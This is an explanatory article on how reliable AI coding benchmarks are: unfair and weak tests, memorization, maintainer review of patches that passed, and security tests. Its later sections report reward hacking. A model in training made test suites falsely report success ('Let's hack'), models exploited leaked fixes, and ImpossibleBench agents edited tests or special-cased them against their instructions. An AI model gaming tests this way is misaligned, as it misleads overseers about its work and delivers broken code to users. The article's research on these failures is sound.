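One of the over-strict cases is pylint-4551. Pylint checks Python code for mistakes and comes with a tool that draws diagrams of a program's classes. The issue asked for these diagrams to show type hints, the notes in which programmers record what kind of value a variable holds. The test file begins by importing three functions:

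```
from pylint.pyreverse.utils import get_annotation, get_visibility, infer_node
```

The developer wrote `get_annotation` as part of the repair, and the issue never mentions it. If a patch does the same job in a function with another name, or without a new function, Python stops at this line and runs none of the tests in the file. SWE-bench's original filter was meant to remove tasks whose tests depend on a new name. This task passed both the filter and a review by three people.

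In sympy-18199, the tests cover work that the task description leaves out. SymPy's function `nthroot_mod` looks for whole numbers *x* such that *x*<sup>*n*</sup> and *a* leave the same remainder after division by *p*. According to the issue, the function misses the answer *x* = 0 when *a* is a multiple of *p*. For example, 0<sup>5</sup> and 289 both leave remainder 0 after division by 17. But the developer's pull request resolved three issues and also made the function work when *p* is not prime. Models often fixed the issue they were given but failed the tests for the other two.

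*PAIChecker* (2026) traces this kind of unfairness to how SWE-bench builds its tasks. Each task pairs one issue with one pull request, but the pull request may do several things. Reviewers who read only the issue and the tests can miss the mismatch because each test is a sensible check of the pull request.

The 59.4% applies only to tasks that o3 had trouble with. For the whole benchmark, the calculation is

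$$\frac{0.594\times 138}{500} = \frac{82}{500} = 16.4\%.$$

If the engineers were right about those 82 tasks, at least 16.4% of all the tasks are flawed, because the audit didn't cover the other 362. The minimum share with tests that reject correct solutions may be lower. OpenAI's summary describes all 82 as having such tests, but the detailed results also allow for faults in the problem description and give no details of the seven miscellaneous cases. Excluding those seven leaves 75 tasks, or 15%.

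A system that solved every task except the 82 would score 83.6%, not far above the best score at the time. Treating every failure as a wrong program is therefore risky. METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) does this in its main analysis by assuming that maintainers would reject any patch that fails the tests.

Epoch AI, a research institute that runs its own evaluations, had earlier estimated a lower error rate of 5–10%, according to its *SWE-bench Verified* page. It now marks the benchmark as "Flawed". In an earlier check, Epoch AI had also selected tasks that systems failed, inspecting 40 of the 85 that none of the five leading systems could solve.

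### Passing an unfair test from memory

Some systems pass unfair tests anyway. Aggarwal and Hu (2026) suggest in *Spec-Test Coverage Gap* that such a system may have guessed the missing requirement, inferred it from the rest of the codebase, or remembered it from training. SWE-bench's tasks come from public projects, so a model's training data may well include the developer's repair.

OpenAI first noticed signs of this when GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that its reviewers had judged almost impossible. In django-14725, the tests require a new parameter, `edit_only`, which the description doesn't explicitly ask for. While working on the task, GPT-5.2 wrote that such a parameter was "maybe added around 4.1 or 4.2", referring to Django versions. The parameter was added in 4.1, which came out after the version of the codebase used in the task, so the model was using knowledge of later Django development.

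Passing a fair task is little evidence that a model memorized the answer, since a good programmer could have solved the task without seeing the answer. Passing an unfair task is more suspicious, and the more arbitrary the requirement, the more so. A model could plausibly guess a function's name, but hardly a two-sentence warning containing two version numbers.

Unfair tests can also put models in the wrong order. Take the 16.4% as the true share of unfair tasks, and suppose that model A solves 90% of the fair tasks and none of the unfair ones. Model B solves only 85% of the fair tasks but remembers the answers to half of the unfair ones:

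$$A = 0.90\times 0.836 = 75.2\% \qquad B = 0.85\times 0.836 + 0.5\times 0.164 = 79.3\%$$

Model B scores higher although it is the weaker programmer. Lucky guesses could also produce this wrong ranking, but memorization is the more likely cause of so large a difference.

OpenAI also tested directly whether models remembered the tasks. GPT-5 questioned GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview about each task for up to 15 rounds, while a judge model rated how much they revealed. Because GPT-5 had the reference patch and could have given away the answer, a second judge checked the strongest cases for leaks. All three models reproduced the fix or specific wording from the task description for some tasks. Given only the identifier of a Django task, Gemini 3 Flash supplied the new pattern for checking usernames and the line numbers where it belonged.

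Some of the published examples are weaker evidence of memorization. GPT-5.2 received part of an issue's title, which said that Django should not query the database when the username is missing. It proposed skipping the query when either the username or the password is missing, which is what the reference patch does. The hint already mentioned the username, and a careful programmer might have thought of the password without having seen the patch. The published examples show that each model had seen some of the tasks, but OpenAI didn't report how many, or how many points memorization adds to a score.

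### SWE-Bench Pro, twice over

In February 2026, OpenAI advised other developers to switch to SWE-Bench Pro. Its makers had tried to prevent underspecified tasks by adding a list of requirements and the names of any new functions that the tests use to each description. The best score on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. On July 8, OpenAI withdrew the advice, as The Stack's *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests* reports.

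OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* explains why. An automated filter read the instructions, the tests and models' attempts at each task, and flagged 286 of the 731. OpenAI then reviewed the 286 in two ways:

1. AI agents investigated each task several times. They could run the tests and read the surrounding code, which helped them tell a real gap in the description from one that the project's conventions fill. A researcher read their reports and made the final decision. This review judged 200 tasks broken, or 27.4% of the benchmark.
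2. Five experienced engineers reviewed each task. They formed an opinion from the description, tests and reference patch before looking at the filter's analysis. This review judged 249 tasks broken, or 34.1%.

OpenAI summarizes the two results as about 30%. Both results could be too low, because nobody reviewed the 445 tasks that the filter did not flag. They could also be too high, because the engineers saw only flagged tasks and so had reason to expect something wrong with each. Mixing in some unflagged tasks would have shown how often the engineers call an ordinary task broken.

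The two reviews disagreed most about tests that check too little. The agents' review found that these low-coverage tests were the main problem in 4.1% of the benchmark (about 30 tasks), while the engineers put the figure at 9.4% (about 69 tasks). Both reviews found more over-strict tests and underspecified descriptions in SWE-Bench Pro, which never went through the 2024 screening, than that screening was supposed to leave in SWE-bench Verified.

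#### The makers' repairs

Scale AI, which developed SWE-Bench Pro, published a repaired version with Reflection AI in October. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) changed 391 of the 731 tasks and discarded another 89, together 66% of the benchmark.

| Main problem | Repaired | Discarded |
|---|---|---|
| Tests require something unstated | 119 | 22 |
| Description contradicts the tests | 10 | 5 |
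| Description gives away the solution | 18 | 4 |
| Tests check too little | 1 | 33 |
| Faulty grading program or environment | 228 | 19 |
| Other | 15 | 6 |

This 66% can't be compared directly with OpenAI's 30% as a rate of broken tasks, because nearly half of the 480 are changes to grading files, such as running only the relevant tests instead of a project's whole suite. Some of the faults they fixed had produced wrong verdicts, for example by exhausting the computer's memory, but others may never have affected a grade. Unstated requirements and contradictions, which are closest to what OpenAI was looking for, account for 156 tasks, or 21%.

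Two automated audits flagged 200 tasks for closer review. The first compared each task's description with its tests and reference patch. The second ran four combinations of model and software on every task and used a judge model to decide whether the system or the task was at fault for each failure. The second audit caught 39 tasks that the first missed, because some unfair requirements are noticeable only when a good solution fails. Twenty-three engineers then spent 404 hours checking every flag, about two hours per task, and rejected the flags on 45 tasks.

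Dan and colleagues repaired tasks under the rule that a description must state any behaviour the hidden tests check. They didn't loosen any test. One task asked for a scanner that lists the applications on a Mac. When a program's name was unreadable, two of the systems reported the folder name "Sample.app", but the test expected "Sample". The repaired description says to remove the ".app" ending. All five systems that then tried the task solved it, although none had before.

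A second engineer, who had seen neither the original task nor the reference patch, wrote a solution from each repaired description. The repair went into the new version only if that solution passed the tests. A passing solution shows that someone could solve the task from the description alone, which is better evidence than an opinion about the wording. However, it is only one person's solution, and another valid one might still fail. This process also doesn't help with tests that check too little, since weak tests make the second engineer's solution more likely to pass.

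Claude Opus 5 solves 99.4% of the 642 remaining tasks, and at least one leading model solves each of them. Dan and colleagues take this as independent confirmation that every task is solvable. That is convincing for tasks with a blind human solution, but contamination weakens the argument for the rest, because a model could pass an unfair test by reproducing a fix memorized from its training data. The new version cuts off network access during the attempt so that models cannot look up the developer's fix, but Dan and colleagues acknowledge that this does not prevent memorization. Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks models, had dropped SWE-Bench Pro after finding models that copied solutions from the projects' histories, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*.

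### Loosening the tests and grading again

All three reviews relied on somebody's judgment that a test was unfair. Aggarwal and Hu, at Purdue University, looked for overly strict tests in SWE-bench Verified and SWE-Bench Pro, then tried to confirm their findings by running code.

Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol each received the description and tests of every task, but not the reference patch. Each model had to judge whether every correct solution that competent developers might write from the description alone would pass the tests. A task counted as unfair only if both models judged it unfair. On tasks whose status was known from earlier human reviews and model results, this method caught 89% of the unfair ones and wrongly flagged 4% of the fair ones. These were clear cases, so accuracy on borderline tasks is probably lower.

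The two models flagged 117 tasks in SWE-bench Verified (23%) and 258 in SWE-Bench Pro (35%). On average, the 30 best systems on the SWE-bench Verified leaderboard solved 31% of the flagged tasks in that benchmark and 88% of the others. In one flagged task, django-16667, a date-entry form crashed when a user submitted an enormous year. The test requires the form to return exactly "0-0-0". A patch fails if it stops the crash but returns what the user typed, as the form already does for other invalid dates.

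Next, Aggarwal and Hu collected 2,186 patches that had failed the fail-to-pass tests of flagged tasks without breaking anything else. Claude loosened each task's tests where the description left a choice open. The loosened tests still had to fail on the unrepaired code and pass on the reference patch. Of the collected patches, 1,331 (61%) passed the loosened tests.

But loosening any test makes it easier to pass. To measure this effect, the researchers had Claude loosen tests that neither model had flagged, and 29% of the failed patches for those tasks then passed. Most of the passing patches came from five tasks. In four of the five, the inspected patches fixed the reported case but missed a closely related one, so the original tests had correctly rejected them. Comparing 61% with 29% therefore gives better support for the flags than the 61% alone. The 95% confidence interval for the difference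 is 14 to 50 points. Counting all 1,331 patches as correct would add 33 to 60 solved tasks to each of the 30 systems, which Aggarwal and Hu describe as an upper bound.

*What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (2026) uses a different standard of proof in its audit of SWE-Gym, a related collection of tasks for training AI systems. It counts a test suite as over-strict only if a model writes an alternative solution and the tests reject it. The audit classified the tests for 1,091 of 2,265 tasks (48%) as over-strict. Running the solution proves that the tests reject it, but here too a model judges whether the solution is reasonable.

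### Why the percentages differ

The audits' figures range from 16.4% to 68.3%, largely because they looked at different tasks and used different rules.

| Audit | Tasks reviewed | Result | Would mostly miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | 1,699 random SWE-bench tasks | 68.3% removed | Wrong patches that pass; habits that all three reviewers share |
| OpenAI, February 2026 | 138 of 500 that o3 did not consistently solve | 82 flawed (16.4% of 500) | Any flaw in a task that o3 reliably passes |
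| OpenAI, July 2026 | 286 of 731 that a filter flagged | 200 or 249 broken (27.4% or 34.1% of 731) | Flaws that the filter didn't notice |
| Dan and colleagues | All 731 | 480 changed or discarded (66%) | Valid solutions unlike the one an engineer tried; weak tests that look thorough |
| Aggarwal and Hu | All 500 and all 731 | 117 and 258 flagged (23% and 35%) | Weak tests; conventions visible only in the codebase |
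| *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* | 2,265 SWE-Gym tasks | 1,091 with over-strict tests (48%) | Valid solutions that the models didn't think of |

The 2024 screening and the February audit differ most in how they chose tasks. The screening drew tasks at random, so its percentage describes SWE-bench as a whole, although one cautious reviewer could push it up. The audit started from o3's failures, which is an efficient way to find false rejections because tests that pass every attempt have not rejected a correct solution. This method is useless for finding false acceptances, since o3 would have passed every attempt at a task whose tests accepted any patch, and the engineers would never have reviewed that task.

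Random samples avoid this problem but are often small. ProPakistani's *New Benchmark Ends Competition Among Leading AI Models* (2026) reports that Datacurve, which makes a competing benchmark, drew 30 random tasks from SWE-Bench Pro and ran ten model configurations on each task three times. About a third of the verdicts Datacurve reviewed were wrong, according to VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard*. OpenAI's 30% is close to this figure but counts tasks rather than attempts, so the similarity may be a coincidence. A single broken task can produce anywhere from 0 to 30 wrong verdicts, depending on what the systems submit.

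Reviewers also flag different tasks depending on what they look for. On 644 SWE-Gym tasks, an automated auditor called SPICE, which applies OpenAI's 2024 criteria, flagged 143. *PAIChecker*'s tool, which looks for mismatches between issue and pull request, flagged 281. The two tools had 78 flagged tasks in common, compared with about 62 expected by chance.

None of these audits was well suited to counting tests that accept wrong programs. In SWE-Bench Pro, OpenAI's two reviews put low-coverage tests at 4.1% and 9.4%, and Dan and colleagues repaired or discarded 34 tasks (4.7%) for this reason. In one of those tasks, the tests for a new cache (a store of recent results) checked only its error handling, so a cache that never stored anything would pass. SWE-ABS, by contrast, rejected passing patches in nearly two thirds of the SWE-Bench Pro tasks it sampled. That share may be too high, but the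 gap is large enough to suggest that people find it hard to spot weak tests by reading them. An unfair requirement is visible in the tests, often as a name or a message in quotation marks, but to notice a missing check, the reader has to think of the wrong program that it would have caught.

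## Expert review of code that passed its tests

People can look for what a test suite misses by reviewing the programs that passed it, rather than the suite itself. Maintainers of open-source projects already do this kind of review when they read each proposed change and decide whether to merge it (accept it into the main codebase). METR (2026), a research organization that measures what AI systems can do, asked maintainers to review AI-written patches that had passed the tests in SWE-bench Verified.

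Maintainers judge code on more than correctness. For example, a leap-year function could look up each year in a hard-coded list of all 2,424 leap years from 1 to 9999. It would be right for every year in that range, but few maintainers would merge it, because one line of code can do the same thing. Maintainers can also merge an incorrect patch if they miss the fault.

### How METR ran the review

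METR recruited four maintainers by email, two from scikit-learn and one each from Sphinx and pytest. These three projects supply 95 of the benchmark's 500 tasks. The maintainers reviewed 296 AI patches from five models: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. METR's counts for each model add up to 265 patches that passed the tests, so the other 31 are presumably the failing patches METR used for a separate check.

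METR also submitted 47 human patches, the developers' own fixes for a random half of the tasks. The maintainers knew that some patches came from people, but METR did not tell them which. They reviewed each patch on GitHub and either accepted it or requested changes, giving their main reason. They also estimated, from 0% to 100%, how close each patch was to something they would merge.

A maintainer could see several models' fixes for the same bug. METR put these fixes in separate batches and found no sign that maintainers became stricter or more lenient as the review went on.

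### What the 68% baseline means

The projects had merged all 47 human patches, yet the maintainers accepted only about 68% of them. Still, they rated the patches 90% of the way to being mergeable on average, and rated about 85% of them at least 80% of the way there. Most of the disagreement therefore seems to be about finishing touches, which maintainers may differ on requiring.

The 68% reflects more than noise, because a project's standards can change over the years and some of the old patches may contain faults that the original reviewers missed. METR also didn't have two maintainers judge the same patch, so the study doesn't measure how often they would disagree. Still, if experts reject almost a third of the changes that their own projects merged, a single accept-or-reject decision is an unreliable label for a patch.

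Maintainers would accept only about 68 of 100 human patches like the ones their projects merged, so METR divides the acceptance rate for AI patches by 68%. Suppose an AI system submits 100 patches, 58 pass the tests, and the maintainers accept 23 of those. The maintainers' score is 35 points below the test score. Dividing 23 by 0.68 gives about 34, which reduces the gap to 24 points. The test score needs no adjustment because every human patch passes the tests.

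These numbers are close to METR's real averages, which can be worked out from its reported gaps of 34.9 points before scaling and 24.2 after. Those averages imply that maintainers accepted about 40% of the AI patches that passed the tests, or just under 60% after scaling. METR says in its summary that maintainers would reject roughly half of the passing patches even after scaling, slightly more than these averages suggest.

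Scaling assumes that maintainers are equally likely to turn down a good patch whoever wrote it. They may have recognized some of the human patches, which were already part of their projects, and that would raise the baseline and make the AI patches look worse. The baseline also comes from only 47 patches, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 54% to 80%, which would put the scaled gap between about 15 and 29 points. METR's standard error of 2.7 points doesn't include this uncertainty.

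The gap appeared in all three projects, ranging from 18.3 points for scikit-learn to 43.1 for pytest. METR also found that, from older to newer models, maintainers' acceptance rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than test scores did. It considers this evidence weak because the difference shrinks to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1, when the comparison includes only models that were the best available at release.

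### Incorrect patches and badly written ones

Maintainers could give one of three main reasons for requesting changes:

- *Core functionality.* The patch doesn't fix the reported problem, or the fix has bugs.
- *Breaks other code.* The patch damages something elsewhere in the project.
- *Code quality.* The patch is too long, ignores the project's conventions, or is otherwise badly written.

A patch that fails to fix the problem or breaks other code is incorrect, so it is a false acceptance if it passes the tests. Poor quality alone doesn't make a patch incorrect. The 24.2-point gap includes rejections for all three reasons, plus some that METR couldn't classify, so it is not a false-acceptance rate.

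METR breaks down the rejections by model but gives no overall percentage for each reason. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had many more patches accepted than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but also more that passed the tests and failed on core functionality. The improvement from Opus 4 to Sonnet 4.5 was mostly in code quality, and GPT-5's code quality was well below that of the Anthropic models. The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected* points out that many of the rejections were for functional errors, not style.

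Even counting only the rejections for functional errors wouldn't give an exact false-acceptance rate. Maintainers can miss faults, especially when they read code without running tests, and METR had told them the patches passed an automated check. They can also reject a patch for behaviour the issue never specified. Wang, Pradel and Liu's estimate that about 11% of accepted patches were wrong doesn't contradict METR's figures, since it covers different AI systems and counts only clear faults.

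### Limits of the study

METR doesn't claim that AI systems can't write mergeable code. Each system had one attempt and no feedback, while human developers usually revise their patches after a reviewer comments. The study compared the AI systems' first submissions with 47 human patches that had already been through their projects' review. METR thinks better instructions might fix many of the quality problems.

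The review was also not fully realistic. Projects normally run tests and style checks automatically on every proposed change, but METR couldn't keep these running on old versions of the code, so maintainers may have missed faults that the checks would have caught. METR also asked maintainers not to penalize patches for lacking new tests, which a project would normally require, so the AI patches were held to a lower standard in that respect.

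The results cover three Python projects and one way of running the models. The newest model tested, Claude Sonnet 4.5, was several generations old by October 2026, and METR says later models might do better.

### Why METR and OpenAI disagree about unfair tests

METR had assumed that maintainers would reject every patch that failed the tests. To check this, it had maintainers review 31 failing patches for 27 issues. The tests had rejected a valid patch on only one issue (3.7%). OpenAI found serious flaws in a far higher share of difficult tasks (59.4%), but the two organizations selected and counted their cases differently.

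OpenAI audited only tasks that its o3 model had trouble with, and the flawed tasks it found make up at least 16.4% of the whole benchmark. The five models in METR's study failed about 42% of their attempts on average, so many of those failures were probably on fair tasks, where the patch was wrong.

OpenAI also counted a task as flawed if its tests *could* reject a valid solution, whereas METR counted an issue only if the tests *had* rejected a patch that a maintainer would merge. If a task has an unfair test but the AI system's patch is also wrong or badly written, only OpenAI's count includes it. Maintainers may also be stricter than OpenAI's reviewers because they know their project's past decisions. A scikit-learn maintainer might reject a patch that makes the ignored `copy` setting work because the project had decided to phase the setting out.

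The 3.7% is also very uncertain. METR's 31 patches came from a pilot and a later check, not from random sampling. Even in a random sample, one case in 27 would be consistent with a true rate of up to about 19%. That range includes both OpenAI's 16.4% and Epoch AI's earlier estimate of 5–10%.

Correcting for a rate of 3.7% hardly changes METR's main result. But if maintainers would accept 19% of the patches that failed the tests, their scaled score would rise by almost 12 points, and the gap would fall from 24 points to about 12.

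### METR's smaller study from 2025

METR's *Research Update* (2025) compared test results with its own code review. Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 tasks from two open-source projects: 15 from stdlib, a JavaScript library, and three from Hypothesis, a Python testing tool. The projects' developers had taken an average of 1.3 hours per task. The model's patches passed the developers' tests 38% of the time, plus or minus 19 percentage points.

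METR's staff then reviewed 15 patches, each for a different task. They judged that none could be merged without changes, including the four that had passed the tests.

| Problem | Among the 4 that passed the tests | Among the 11 that failed |
|---|---|---|
| Core functionality missing or wrong | 25% | 100% |
| Too few new tests | 100% | 91% |
| Missing or poor documentation | 75% | 89% |
| Formatting or type errors | 75% | 73% |
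| Other quality problems | 50% | 64% |

Four patches are far too few for an estimate, but they show how much the two standards differ. METR found a functional problem in only one of the four and inadequate tests in all of them. In the 2026 study, METR asked maintainers to overlook missing tests, so the lack of tests would not have counted against these patches. METR's staff estimated that fixing each patch would take 26 minutes on average, but they called this a rough guess and were not maintainers of either project.

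One task asked for a function that cuts out part of a text without splitting characters such as emoji, which a computer may store in several pieces. METR judged that the AI system's function behaved the same as the developer's, and the tests were thorough enough to support this. But the function was longer than necessary and did not use an existing helper function. The patch also lacked proper tests and documentation and had formatting errors.

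In another task, the AI system had to write a function that runs a given piece of code on every item in a list. Its function returned the list, while the developer's returned nothing, and the two treated missing items differently. The tests covered neither difference, and METR's reviewer couldn't tell from the instructions which behaviour was right.

Both projects are large and have high standards for documentation and tests. Code that their maintainers would reject could still suit someone who needs a script for one afternoon.

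### Security tests on working code

Maintainers apply requirements that are not written in the task. One of these is security, which researchers can check by running code. Functional tests check that a program does what its users want. Security tests check for vulnerabilities, which are faults that let an attacker misuse the program.

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Is Vibe Coding Safe?*, introduced SusVibes, a benchmark of 186 requests for features in real Python projects. ("Vibe coding" means describing what one wants to an AI system and using the code with little review.) They built each task from a vulnerability that human developers had once written and later fixed:

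1. Find a past change that fixed a vulnerability and added tests for it.
2. Go back to the version just before the fix and delete the vulnerable feature.
3. Have a language model write a request for the missing feature that leaves out the security requirements.
4. Run the AI system's code on the project's earlier functional tests and on the tests that came with the fix.

SusVibes includes a task only if the old vulnerable version passed the functional tests and failed the security tests, and the fixed version passed both. Every functional suite in it therefore accepts at least one insecure program. People also checked the security tests and rewrote those that accepted only one particular fix, so that other secure solutions could pass.

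The system with the highest functional score was Claude 4 Sonnet running in SWE-agent, a program that lets a model edit and run code. It passed the functional tests on 57% of tasks and both the functional and security tests on 11.8%, so 79.3% of its working solutions were insecure, although the prompt included a general reminder about security. Telling it which kind of vulnerability to avoid raised the share of tasks that passed both sets of tests only to 15.1%.

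One task was to write Django's `verify_password` function, which checks a password when someone logs in. If an account has no usable password, the secure version still runs the slow check. Claude 4 Sonnet's version returned immediately. Its answer was right, but an attacker who timed the replies could find out which usernames exist.

Endor Labs, a security company, ran newer models on SusVibes tasks. In September 2026, Claude Fable 5.1 passed the functional tests on 87.2% of tasks and both the functional and security tests on 37.4%, the best result in each category on the company's leaderboard. In the spring, Endor Labs had reported that Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, passed the functional tests on 84.4% of tasks with Claude Opus 4.6, but both sets on only 7.8%. A later copy of the leaderboard lists the second figure as 11.2%. Endor Labs has acknowledged that its earlier scoring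 method sometimes passed insecure solutions and failed secure ones. It also found that some systems had inflated their scores by cheating, for example by looking up the historical fix.

#### A larger benchmark from October 2026

*Last Secure Code Benchmark* (Wu, Ge and colleagues, 2026) tested six recent models on 450 tasks in seven programming languages. The tasks come from 150 real vulnerabilities. For each one, the AI system must write the affected function, the whole file, or a large part of the project. The instructions describe only what the code should do.

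Security tests can be as flawed as any other tests. Many of the tests that Wu and colleagues inherited looked for certain text in the code, so a program could sometimes pass because its comments contained that text. Five security experts rewrote the tests to attack the running program and observe the result. To confirm that comments could no longer make a program pass, the researchers pasted the fix into the vulnerable code as comments and required this version to fail.

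The six models passed the functional tests on 73.6% to 91.3% of the 450 tasks, but passed both sets of tests on only 16.4% to 25.1%. On 252 tasks, none of the models wrote code that passed both.

In one task, the model Kimi K3 had to write code for importing uploaded files in YAML, a text format for data. Its code used a YAML library's default settings, which let an uploaded file determine what kinds of objects the program creates. Attackers can sometimes use this to run their own code on the server. Kimi K3's solution passed all 14 functional tests but failed all four security tests. Two other models used the library's safe mode and passed all the tests.

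Some of the vulnerabilities occur because the tasks don't ask for secure code. Wu and colleagues added one sentence to each task asking that the code also be free of plausible vulnerabilities, then retested four of the models. The share of tasks on which GPT-5.6 Sol passed both sets of tests rose from 24.7% to 46.2%, with almost no drop in functional tests passed. Two other models improved by 15 to 17 points, while DeepSeek V4 Pro barely changed.

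| System and tasks | Passed functional tests | Passed both | Working solutions that failed security tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-agent with Claude 4 Sonnet, SusVibes | 57.0% | 11.8% | 79% |
| Claude Fable 5.1, SusVibes tasks run by Endor Labs | 87.2% | 37.4% | 57% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Wu and colleagues | 89.1% | 24.7% | 72% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol with the reminder, Wu and colleagues | 87.6% | 46.2% | 47% |

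The researchers chose tasks on which human developers had already written a vulnerability, and many programming tasks offer no opportunity for one, so the last column doesn't estimate how much AI-written code is insecure in general. But the vulnerabilities came from real projects, and the results show that passing functional tests is weak evidence of security on tasks like these.

Memorization can raise or lower these scores. A model that remembers the fix from its training data may look better at security than it is, as Endor Labs suspected of some systems. But Wu and colleagues found that Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol often reproduced the original project's code from memory, including the vulnerability.

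Another benchmark, *SecureVibeBench* (2025), checks each working patch for the original vulnerability, then scans it for risky code patterns that could indicate faults its security tests might miss. If the scan finds a new risk, the benchmark labels the patch "suspicious" rather than "vulnerable", because these scans often raise false alarms. The best system wrote correct and secure code on 23.8% of the 105 tasks, according to *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026).

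*SecureVibe* (2026) compared the secure and insecure solutions that GPT-5.6 Sol wrote for SusVibes tasks. All the solutions passed the functional tests. When the solution was secure, the model had more often planned for the relevant risk and tested for it. This is a correlation, and it could also arise because the risk was more obvious in some tasks.

It can be hard to say whether insecure code is also incorrect. Hardly anyone who asks for a file importer wants strangers to run code through it, so the YAML solution is wrong by any reasonable reading of the task. Other cases depend on a policy that the instructions leave out, such as which data a reply may reveal. The models passed both sets of tests in only 0.7% of attempts at tasks of that kind, compared with 34.3% for memory safety, where the defence is usually a check that careful programmers include anyway. If the instructions don't say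 who may see a customer's address, a grader who marks the code as insecure for showing it has to supply the missing rule.

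## Programs written or trained to pass the tests

The security holes in working code, and most of the faults that stronger tests and expert reviewers found, appear to have been ordinary oversights. An error rate measured on such programs shows how often a test suite misses mistakes made without regard to the tests. The rate can be far higher for programs found by searching for anything that passes, or written by a model trained with test results as its reward, because search and training both favour wrong programs that the suite happens to accept.

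### Automated repair before language models

Researchers ran into this problem with automated program repair, well before language models could write useful patches. The best-known early tool, GenProg, started from a faulty program and a test suite with at least one failing test. It deleted statements or copied in others from elsewhere in the program, then made further changes to the variants that passed more tests. It stopped when one passed the whole suite. Its developers reported in 2012 that it had repaired 55 of 105 bugs in large C programs.

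Qi, Long and colleagues (2015) checked these patches and those from two related tools, RSRepair and AE, in *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems*. They first reran the tests and found that many patches had never really passed, because some of the original test scripts ignored a program's output and checked only whether it finished without reporting an error. They then read the patches that did pass and judged whether each one fixed the bug.

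| Tool | Bugs reported as repaired | Bugs with a patch that really passed | Bugs with a correct patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| GenProg | 55 | 18 | 2 |
| RSRepair | 24 | 10 | 2 |
| AE | 54 | 27 | 3 |

Most of the wrong patches amounted to deleting functionality. If a feature crashes and no test requires it to work, removing the feature is a quick way to pass the tests. Developers seldom fix crashes this way, so a test suite can work well for them for years and still be a poor target for an automated search. Qi and colleagues built a tool called Kali that can only delete functionality, and it produced at least as many correct patches as each of the other three tools. They also wrote new tests that exposed the wrong patches and ran GenProg again. The new tests stopped GenProg from accepting those patches, but it found no correct ones to replace them.

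In *Is the Cure Worse Than the Disease?*, Smith, Barr and colleagues (2015) tested GenProg and a similar repair tool on short C programs that students had written for an introductory course. Each assignment had two separate test suites, one from the instructors and one that a tool had generated from a reference solution. The repair tools used one suite to fix the programs, and the researchers ran the results on the other. The second suite served as *held-out tests*, which are tests that a system cannot use while it works.

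The repairs seldom increased the share of held-out tests that a program passed. If a program already passed most tests, the tools were as likely to break held-out tests as to fix them. Test suites with higher coverage led to better patches. Smith and colleagues called the problem overfitting, a machine learning term for a system that fits its training examples but does badly on new ones. Novice programmers overfitted too, and the tools did no worse.

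### What training does to a suite's error rate

GenProg started a new search for each bug without learning from earlier ones. Reinforcement learning, by contrast, changes the model itself. The model attempts many tasks, and training makes the kinds of attempts that earned a reward more likely. If the reward is for passing the tests, training reinforces any kind of attempt that passes them.

Suppose a task is too hard for the model, so every program it writes is wrong. Out of 1,000 programs, 999 contain ordinary mistakes, and a tenth of those pass the tests. The remaining program recognizes the tests and returns the expected outputs, so it always passes. Suppose also that after each round of training, the model's next programs have the same mix as the ones that just passed.

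| Rounds of training | Share of programs that target the tests | Share of wrong programs that pass |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% | 10.1% |
| 1 | 1.0% | 10.9% |
| 2 | 9.1% | 18.2% |
| 3 | 50.0% | 55.0% |
| 4 | 90.9% | 91.8% |
| 5 | 99.0% | 99.1% |

The share of wrong programs that the suite accepts rises from 10% to 99%, even though the suite doesn't change. Real training moves in smaller steps and covers many tasks at once. On a task that the model can solve, correct programs also earn the reward, so programs that target the tests have no advantage. The danger is greatest when a task is hard to solve but a wrong program can easily pass its tests.

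Something like this happened at OpenAI. Baker, Huizinga and colleagues (2025) reported in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* that a model in training on coding tasks had learned to make whole test suites report success without writing the requested code. Researchers call this reward hacking, which means earning the reward without doing the intended task. Rogero (2026), in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, reproduces some of the model's written reasoning. In one passage, the model works out that the tests never exercise the part it can't get to run fast enough, decides to skip that part, and adds "Let's hack." (Rogero writes for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which campaigns against building more powerful AI, but the quotations come from OpenAI's paper.)

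Training can also reward a model for finding an answer left in its environment. Xiaomi's *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026) describes a fault in the official SWE-bench environments, which still contained the developers' later changes. During training, models tended to earn rewards by looking at those changes. Xiaomi cleaned the environments it had built for training and switched to a corrected version of SWE-bench for evaluation.

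### Tests that contradict the specification

When a program passes ordinary tests, it can be hard to tell whether its author was following the specification or the tests, since both usually ask for the same thing. Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025), in *ImpossibleBench*, separated the two by changing the tests until they contradicted the specification. (Nicholas Carlini also ran the C compiler project.)

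They took tasks from SWE-bench Verified and 103 hard contest problems from a benchmark called LiveCodeBench, and had Claude Sonnet 4 alter the tests in two ways:

- *One changed answer.* For example, a function has to count certain whole numbers between 10 and 20. The right answer is 2, but the altered test demands 3.
- *Contradictory tests.* The original test stays, and a new one demands a different answer for the same input.

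After quality checks, 349 of the SWE-bench tasks remained. The agents (AI systems that run commands and edit files on their own) could read and change the tests and submit up to ten times. They were instructed not to modify the tests, and to stop and explain if the tests were wrong. An agent that followed these instructions would score 0%.

GPT-5 passed 76% of the SWE-bench tasks with one changed answer and 54% of those with contradictory tests. It cheated much less often on the contest problems, passing 2.9% of those with one changed answer. Claude models and Qwen3-Coder cheated mainly by editing the tests, while OpenAI's models more often wrote code that behaved differently when tested. Cheating was more common on tasks whose original versions were easy.

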